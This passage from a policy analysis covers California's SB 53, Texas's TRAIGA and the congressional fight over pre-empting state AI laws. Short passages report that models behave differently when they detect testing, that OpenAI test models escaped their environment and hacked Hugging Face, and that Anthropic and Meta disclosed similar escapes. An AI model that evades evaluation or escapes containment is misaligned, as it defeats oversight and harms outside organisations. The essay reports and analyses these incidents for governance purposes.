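Some scholars dismiss such disclosure as "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and nothing else changes. The group accepted that disclosure alone guarantees neither accountability nor compensation. It recommended publishing the information to everyone, so that journalists, academics and campaigners could act on it as well as officials, and planning in advance how to use it. This helps if a bad report drives customers away or leads to a new law, but it does little to stop a company from publishing an alarming assessment and releasing the model anyway.

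In response to concerns about trade secrets, the report argued that developers can safely publish whatever their competitors already know, and give more sensitive material to the government if it can keep the material secure. This is sensible but limited, since outsiders may most need the facts that rivals don't know. The report also argued more broadly that the industry is so secretive, and its practices so immature, that it could disclose much more before doing any real harm to privacy, security or innovation.

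The constitutional objection is that a duty to publish compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that courts are more likely to uphold such duties if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is reasonable. A test result fits that description. A company's estimate of its chance of causing a catastrophe is closer to an opinion, so a developer fighting a disclosure law would probably first challenge any duty to publish that estimate.

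### Which models a law should cover

A law can select which developers or models it covers by the developer's size, the cost of making the model (including training compute), the model's abilities, or its impact once people use it. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy compares these four criteria by when each one can be known, how easily people can agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it.

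If a start-up with 40 employees made Sapling, the invented model distilled from a larger one for $8 million, a threshold based on staff or revenue would not cover it. Neither would the usual American compute threshold of 10^26 operations, because $8 million buys about 1.6 × 10^25 at the prices Oak's maker paid. That is enough to exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25. If Sapling were also nearly as good at hacking as the larger model, and 50 million people used it within a few months, it would exceed any reasonable threshold for abilities or impact.

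The two methods that cover Sapling give results late, however. The start-up knows its staff numbers and can estimate its compute before training begins. It learns Sapling's hacking score only after training, when it is too late to require secure training, and the number of users only after release. If it publishes the weights, it may never know how many people use them. Outsiders can repeat a hacking test, but experts disagree about which tests to trust. Only someone who runs or monitors the data centre can check the compute figure.

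Verification matters because without it, companies may decide for themselves whether a law applies. New York City's law on AI hiring tools left that decision to employers. Most employers published nothing, and outsiders could not tell which of them were exempt.

Another advantage of compute is that experts have fairly settled methods for counting it. But it measures the effort put into a model, while the danger also depends on what the model can do and who gets it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. They also increasingly spend compute on letting a model reason for longer before it answers, which a count of training operations leaves out. When a model is distilled from a larger one, it is also unclear whether to count the larger model's compute.

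Bommasani and colleagues concluded that a compute threshold should not be used alone and works best as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. They were more critical of thresholds based on the developer's size. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential and possibly risky model, while a threshold based on the number of employees might cover a large manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI. They also said legislators should be able to change both what a threshold measures and the number it is set at.

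### From the March draft to the June report

The group published a draft in March 2025 and received over 60 responses, mostly from academics, businesses and non-profits. Some respondents thought the comparison with tobacco was unfair to companies that already published safety reports. Others pointed out that AI evaluation had no agreed standards, that the draft never precisely defined "harm" or "adverse event", and that California might lack the expertise to regulate AI. Some called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, but all of them acknowledged that compute had serious flaws.

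The final text more firmly opposed relying on compute alone and put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of an adverse event. It also discussed free speech, distillation and whistleblowers who are not employees. The group listed many criticisms without answering them and left the definitions to legislators.

The most important additions were about risk. OpenAI had written in April that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and its o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. In May Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. New research also suggested that models can often detect when they are being tested. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy described the effects as benign so far, but the finding complicates its proposals. If a model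 behaves better under test, the results can mislead an independent evaluator as easily as the developer, which makes reports of what models do outside tests more valuable.

### What SB 53 took from the report

Three weeks after the report appeared, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to require disclosures from large AI companies. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the group's recommendations. A legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) also described the bill as an attempt to implement them. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

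| The group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and test results | Large developers publish a frontier AI framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
| Publish data sources and downstream impact | Not required |
| Encourage third-party evaluation | Large developers describe any they use; the law requires none |
| Protect outside researchers | No safe harbour |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Main protections cover employees who work on critical safety risks |
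| Collect incident reports from developers and users | Developers must report, normally within 15 days; the public may report |
| Let agencies widen the definition of an incident | The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature |
| Use compute only as a first filter | 10^26 operations, then $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |

The law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The whistleblower section goes beyond illegal acts,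 as the group suggested, and covers warnings of catastrophic danger. But late amendments limited who qualifies, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, harshly criticized the result. An engineer outside the safety team who sees something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 uses compute as a first filter, but its second filter is the developer's revenue rather than the model's abilities or impact, which the group had favoured. A company in DeepSeek's position could train a very capable model and avoid the main duties because it earned too little.

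The authors accepted that a revenue threshold makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups, and few companies can train a model above 10^26 operations without large revenues or rich investors. Smaller frontier developers also keep some duties, much as in New York. They must still publish a "transparency report" on each model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). But the revenue test, like New York's, would miss a company with rich investors and no customers yet.

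### SB 53 in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered the law, and that the public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI revealed it. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold.

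The hypothetical break-in discussed under New York's law would go unreported for much the same reason. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The group shares some responsibility because it had recommended starting with a narrow definition. It had also designed its reporting system for models already in use, although it said elsewhere that internal testing needed oversight. But it wanted officials to be able to correct such mistakes. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general revise the law's definitions, but the final version removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

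A wider definition alone would not have been enough, because a company can only report an attack it has noticed, and OpenAI says it learned of this one from Hugging Face days later. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition would cover cases where a model gets past another organisation's security and compromises confidential information, even if no one is hurt.

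The state had no specific rule to apply, so it used general ones, much as prosecutors had with Morris. In November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of their escape for weeks. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

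Newsom had meanwhile begun to add the missing verification. In September 2026 he signed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying independent verifiers, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or auditor. On 18 September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) directed officials to study whether to station verifiers inside the laboratories, require a "kill switch" and make developers report more losses of control.

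Some members of the original group joined a follow-up study that defended SB 53 as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, Cuéllar and others, 2026) argued that California still needed better evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents, and preparation for AI that automates AI research. Cuéllar had by then moved to Anthropic, which the law regulates, but he did the work before he left Carnegie.

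The state's own recommendations, published eight days later, go much further than the 2025 report. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a plan for the state to set safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit how AI is used to design its successors.

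These are still proposals. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California bills normally take effect the following January, so a law passed in 2027 would start in 2028 unless two-thirds of the legislature voted to treat it as urgent.

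## Texas's TRAIGA and the attempt in Congress to ban state AI laws

Governor Greg Abbott signed a broad AI law for Texas on 22 June 2025. In the message he filed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he noted that the pending federal budget bill would bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and that states that ignored the ban could lose substantial federal funds. He wrote that he was signing "because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say". If the ban passed, state agencies were to make sure Texas kept its funding. The state's share of the broadband programme at stake was $3.3 billion, according to GovTech.

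The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, has no compute threshold and applies to anyone who does business in Texas or develops or deploys an AI system there. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include software that predicts when a factory machine will need repair. TRAIGA covers far more companies than the RAISE Act and SB 53, which apply to a handful of frontier developers, but it requires much less of each.

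### From Colorado's model to a test of intent

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, proposed a much stricter bill in December 2024. He modelled it on Colorado's AI Act, which requires developers and deployers (those who put a system to use) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The first Texas version would have given developers, distributors and deployers similar duties and required impact assessments, according to AGORA's summary, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*. It would also have made biased results unlawful even if unintended, according to Duane Morris' *Texas' AI Law Is Now in Effect* (2026).

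Businesses objected, and fellow Republicans called the Colorado language too restrictive, as Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025) reported. In March 2025 Capriglione introduced a shorter bill, HB 149, with no category of high-risk systems. The Senate passed it 31–0, and the House approved the final text 121–17. The bill prohibits a few uses of AI, and each ban depends on the developer's or deployer's intent.

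| Prohibited system | Intent required |
|---|---|
| Encourages self-harm, harm to others or crime | An intentional aim to encourage it |
| Unlawfully discriminates against a protected class, such as a race, sex or age group | Intent to discriminate |
| Infringes rights under the US Constitution | Sole intent to do so |
| Produces or distributes child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | Sole intent to do so |
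| Holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child | Intentional development or distribution |

"Sole intent" is especially hard to prove. A company accused of building a system to violate people's rights could answer that it also wanted to make money, and a court that read the words literally might have to rule in its favor.

Two other bans apply only to state and local government, excluding universities and hospital districts. Officials may not use AI to give people a "social score" that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to a breach of their rights. They also may not use AI to identify individuals from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without consent. But this ban applies only if gathering the material would already infringe someone's legal rights, so it forbids little that was lawful before.

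Government agencies must tell members of the public when they are dealing with an AI system, even if that is obvious. Health care providers that use AI in treatment must tell patients, normally by the first day of treatment. TRAIGA does not require other private companies to tell customers or employees anything.

### Enforcement and defences

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. After receiving a complaint through an online form, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, outputs and known limitations. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) notes that the Act does not let the attorney general investigate without a complaint, although the attorney general can act on violations found in investigations under other state laws.

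A company then has 60 days to fix the problem. If it does so, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it could not. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. If a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further action, state agencies can also suspend the company's licence or fine it up to $100,000 more.

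The Act presumes that companies took reasonable care, and it does not hold them liable when someone else misuses their systems. It also protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing. Duane Morris describes following NIST's risk management framework as another defence, but under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the company must also have discovered the violation through an internal review.

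Another, oddly broad defence protects a company from liability if it discovers the violation through feedback from anyone who believes one has occurred. The clause does not explicitly require the company to then stop the violation. Read literally, it could cover a company that learned of its violation from a letter of complaint. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, but none has ruled on the point.

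### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

Suppose a hospital group in Dallas buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor trained it on ten years of the group's hiring decisions, in which managers mostly chose people in their twenties and thirties. The tool recommends interviews for 30% of applicants under 40, but only 15% of equally qualified applicants over 40. No email or design document mentions age.

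Older applicants are half as likely as younger ones to get an interview. Lawyers call this a disparate impact, a worse outcome for a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. TRAIGA states that a disparate impact does not by itself show intent to discriminate, so the hospital group has probably not broken the law. The attorney general would need other evidence of intent, such as an instruction to screen out people who graduated before 1995.

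If the head of personnel sees the figures and keeps using the tool to save time, the case is stronger. It could still fail, because American courts generally distinguish between acting because of a harmful effect and acting in spite of it. A rejected applicant might also have trouble starting an investigation, because the complaint form is for "consumers" and the Act's definition of the term excludes people acting in an employment context.

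Capriglione's first bill would have required the hospital group to assess the tool's impact, which would probably have revealed the gap. The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act may still help the applicants, since it allows some claims based on unequal results. But two federal appeals courts have held that only existing employees can bring such claims, so applicants in Texas might first have to persuade a court to disagree.

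### The case for a veto

Bloomberg Government reported that the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Abbott to veto even the narrower bill, arguing that it would hinder AI development. The bans give little support to this objection, because a company that does not set out to harm anyone has few new duties and has 60 days to correct a mistake.

The attorney general's power to demand documents is a better reason for concern. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, pointed out that the Act punishes only a few intentional harms but expands the state's power to investigate, which could expose many private companies to regulatory review. Even a company that has done nothing wrong may have to pay lawyers to answer a demand.

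Capriglione stressed how TRAIGA differs from Colorado's law, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Those differences address most of R Street's concern about burdens, but they also create the law's main weakness, which is that it requires proof of intent. Intent is hard to prove in any discrimination case, and a system that learns from old decisions can reproduce their bias without anyone intending it. TRAIGA works best against people who set out to build a harmful product and leave evidence of the plan, many of whom were already breaking other laws.

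### TRAIGA's first year

TRAIGA took effect on 1 January 2026, and Texas has been slow to set up the institutions the law created. One is a regulatory sandbox, which lets a company test an AI system for up to 36 months, or longer with permission, while the state waives licensing and some other rules. Participants must report every quarter, and the state cannot waive TRAIGA's own prohibitions.

The Department of Information Resources must design the sandbox in consultation with a new seven-member AI council, which can give advice but cannot make binding rules. The state had still not appointed the council's members in the summer of 2026, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The six agencies in that article were using a separate public-sector sandbox, created by another law. TRAIGA also excuses agencies from new duties in any year when the legislature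 does not fund those duties.

The online complaint form was due by 1 September 2026, and Duane Morris found in May that it was not yet running. The Texas Attorney General now takes complaints about AI systems through the office's privacy form. The legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so its first regular chance to amend the Act comes in January 2027.

Texas appears to have taken no public enforcement action under TRAIGA by December 2026, although Attorney General Ken Paxton sued several technology companies that year. In May he sued Netflix, Meta and Discord under the state's older Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026). On 23 October he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged suicide and helped mass shooters.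 That suit also relied on the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026).

Paxton's choice of the older law makes sense. Under TRAIGA, he would have had to give OpenAI 60 days to fix the problem, then prove that the company intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm or violence. Under the older law, he can argue that OpenAI misled customers about how safe the product was. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, but the total could be large because ChatGPT has so many users.

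Paxton also asked the court to appoint an evaluator who would have to approve new models. That is stricter than anything in TRAIGA, and New York and California had both dropped even a requirement for outside audits from their bills. But a law that only one elected official can enforce depends heavily on that official's priorities. When Paxton sued OpenAI, he was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, noted that Texas had taken no action against Musk, although his chatbot Grok had let users make sexual deepfakes, including of children.

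### How the moratorium failed

The ban that worried Abbott came from Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who added it in May 2025 to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May. The ban would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, criminal laws, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

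Pre-emption is when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. The House text would probably have suspended most of TRAIGA's bans but left its sandbox and the deceptive trade practices law in place. It was awkward for Texas to object, because TRAIGA itself pre-empts any city's rules on the use of AI.

The Senate was handling the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget measure pass by simple majority instead of needing 60 votes to end debate. Reconciliation rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget, so a plain ban on state laws could have been struck from the bill. On 5 June Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition for receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, which extends internet service to poorly connected areas.

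Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, advised on 21 June that this version could stay. A few days later she reportedly asked Cruz to make clear that the condition applied only to $500 million in new money, not to the $42 billion already in the programme. Opponents argued that the revised wording could still apply to the older money. If they were right, Texas could lose $3.3 billion rather than just a share of the $500 million.

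Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium. On 29 June Cruz offered a compromise to Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. The moratorium would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, unless those laws burdened AI too heavily. Blackburn accepted, then withdrew her support the next day because she thought the exemptions were too weak.

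Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Opposition to pre-emption was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium also voted to remove it once their deal had collapsed.

Tamlyn Hunt, the plaintiff in a Hawaii lawsuit over OpenAI's safety commitments, soon cited the vote to argue that Congress had preserved the states' authority over AI, according to MLex's *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025). Hunt's argument overstates the effect of the vote, which left the states with the powers they already had. Courts can still strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

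### One national rule or none

Supporters of the moratorium argued that complying with 50 sets of rules could be expensive, especially for a small company, because a developer usually sells the same model in every state. In June 2025 the law firm DLA Piper (2025) was advising national businesses to coordinate their preparations for TRAIGA with those for Colorado's law and the EU's AI Act. The vendor of the hiring tool might have to assess it for bias because of Colorado's law, even if most of its customers were in Texas. Those customers could then face higher costs because of a legislature they had no vote in electing.

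But these laws rarely contradict each other. A vendor that meets Colorado's stricter standard does not violate Texas's, and the Carnegie Endowment found little conflict between state rules on frontier AI. The compliance cost comes from the combined duties and the work of keeping track of them.

Opponents replied that Congress was offering no federal rules in exchange. A ten-year ban would have left state AI laws unenforceable until 2035, however much the technology advanced, unless Congress acted sooner. Opponents had the better argument in 2025, since the usual justification for overriding state laws is that a national standard will replace them.

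### The order against state laws

By August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). An attempt to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill failed that December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state ones.

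Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that a president cannot pre-empt state law by executive order. The order alone cannot do so, because that power belongs to Congress. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law breaks an existing rule, such as the First Amendment or the constitutional limits on burdening interstate commerce. Withholding grants also requires a basis in the laws that created them. Still, the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can influence a state before any court rules, and Abbott had said in writing that he would put federal funding first.

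In his order, Trump criticised Colorado's law by name, claiming that its rule against unequal results could push AI models towards false answers. That criticism does not apply to TRAIGA, which tests for intent. Colorado's law was due to take effect in February 2026, a month after TRAIGA, but the state postponed it, and AI Law Tracker gives the new date as 1 January 2027.

### From pre-emption to a federal minimum

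In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that combined federal rules with limits on state ones. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act would most obviously have been affected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

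The dispute over state AI laws continued even as senators drafted a stronger federal standard. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies sent the Senate a letter, published by ARI (2026), asking for binding federal standards that still let states add stricter rules. By then, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

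By 4 December, the three main frontier AI bills had all adopted the coalition's position on state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that none would override stronger state laws and called this a remarkable political shift. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsor | How it would work |
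|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations check models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model; independent organisations check it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer | Government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models against federal standards before use or release |

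The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, powers that go far beyond the voluntary agreements it now relies on. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and his co-authors considered the bill's biggest problem.

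Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Obernolte, who worked with Trahan on the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised one. All three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the prospects for bills that leave state laws alone. Any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
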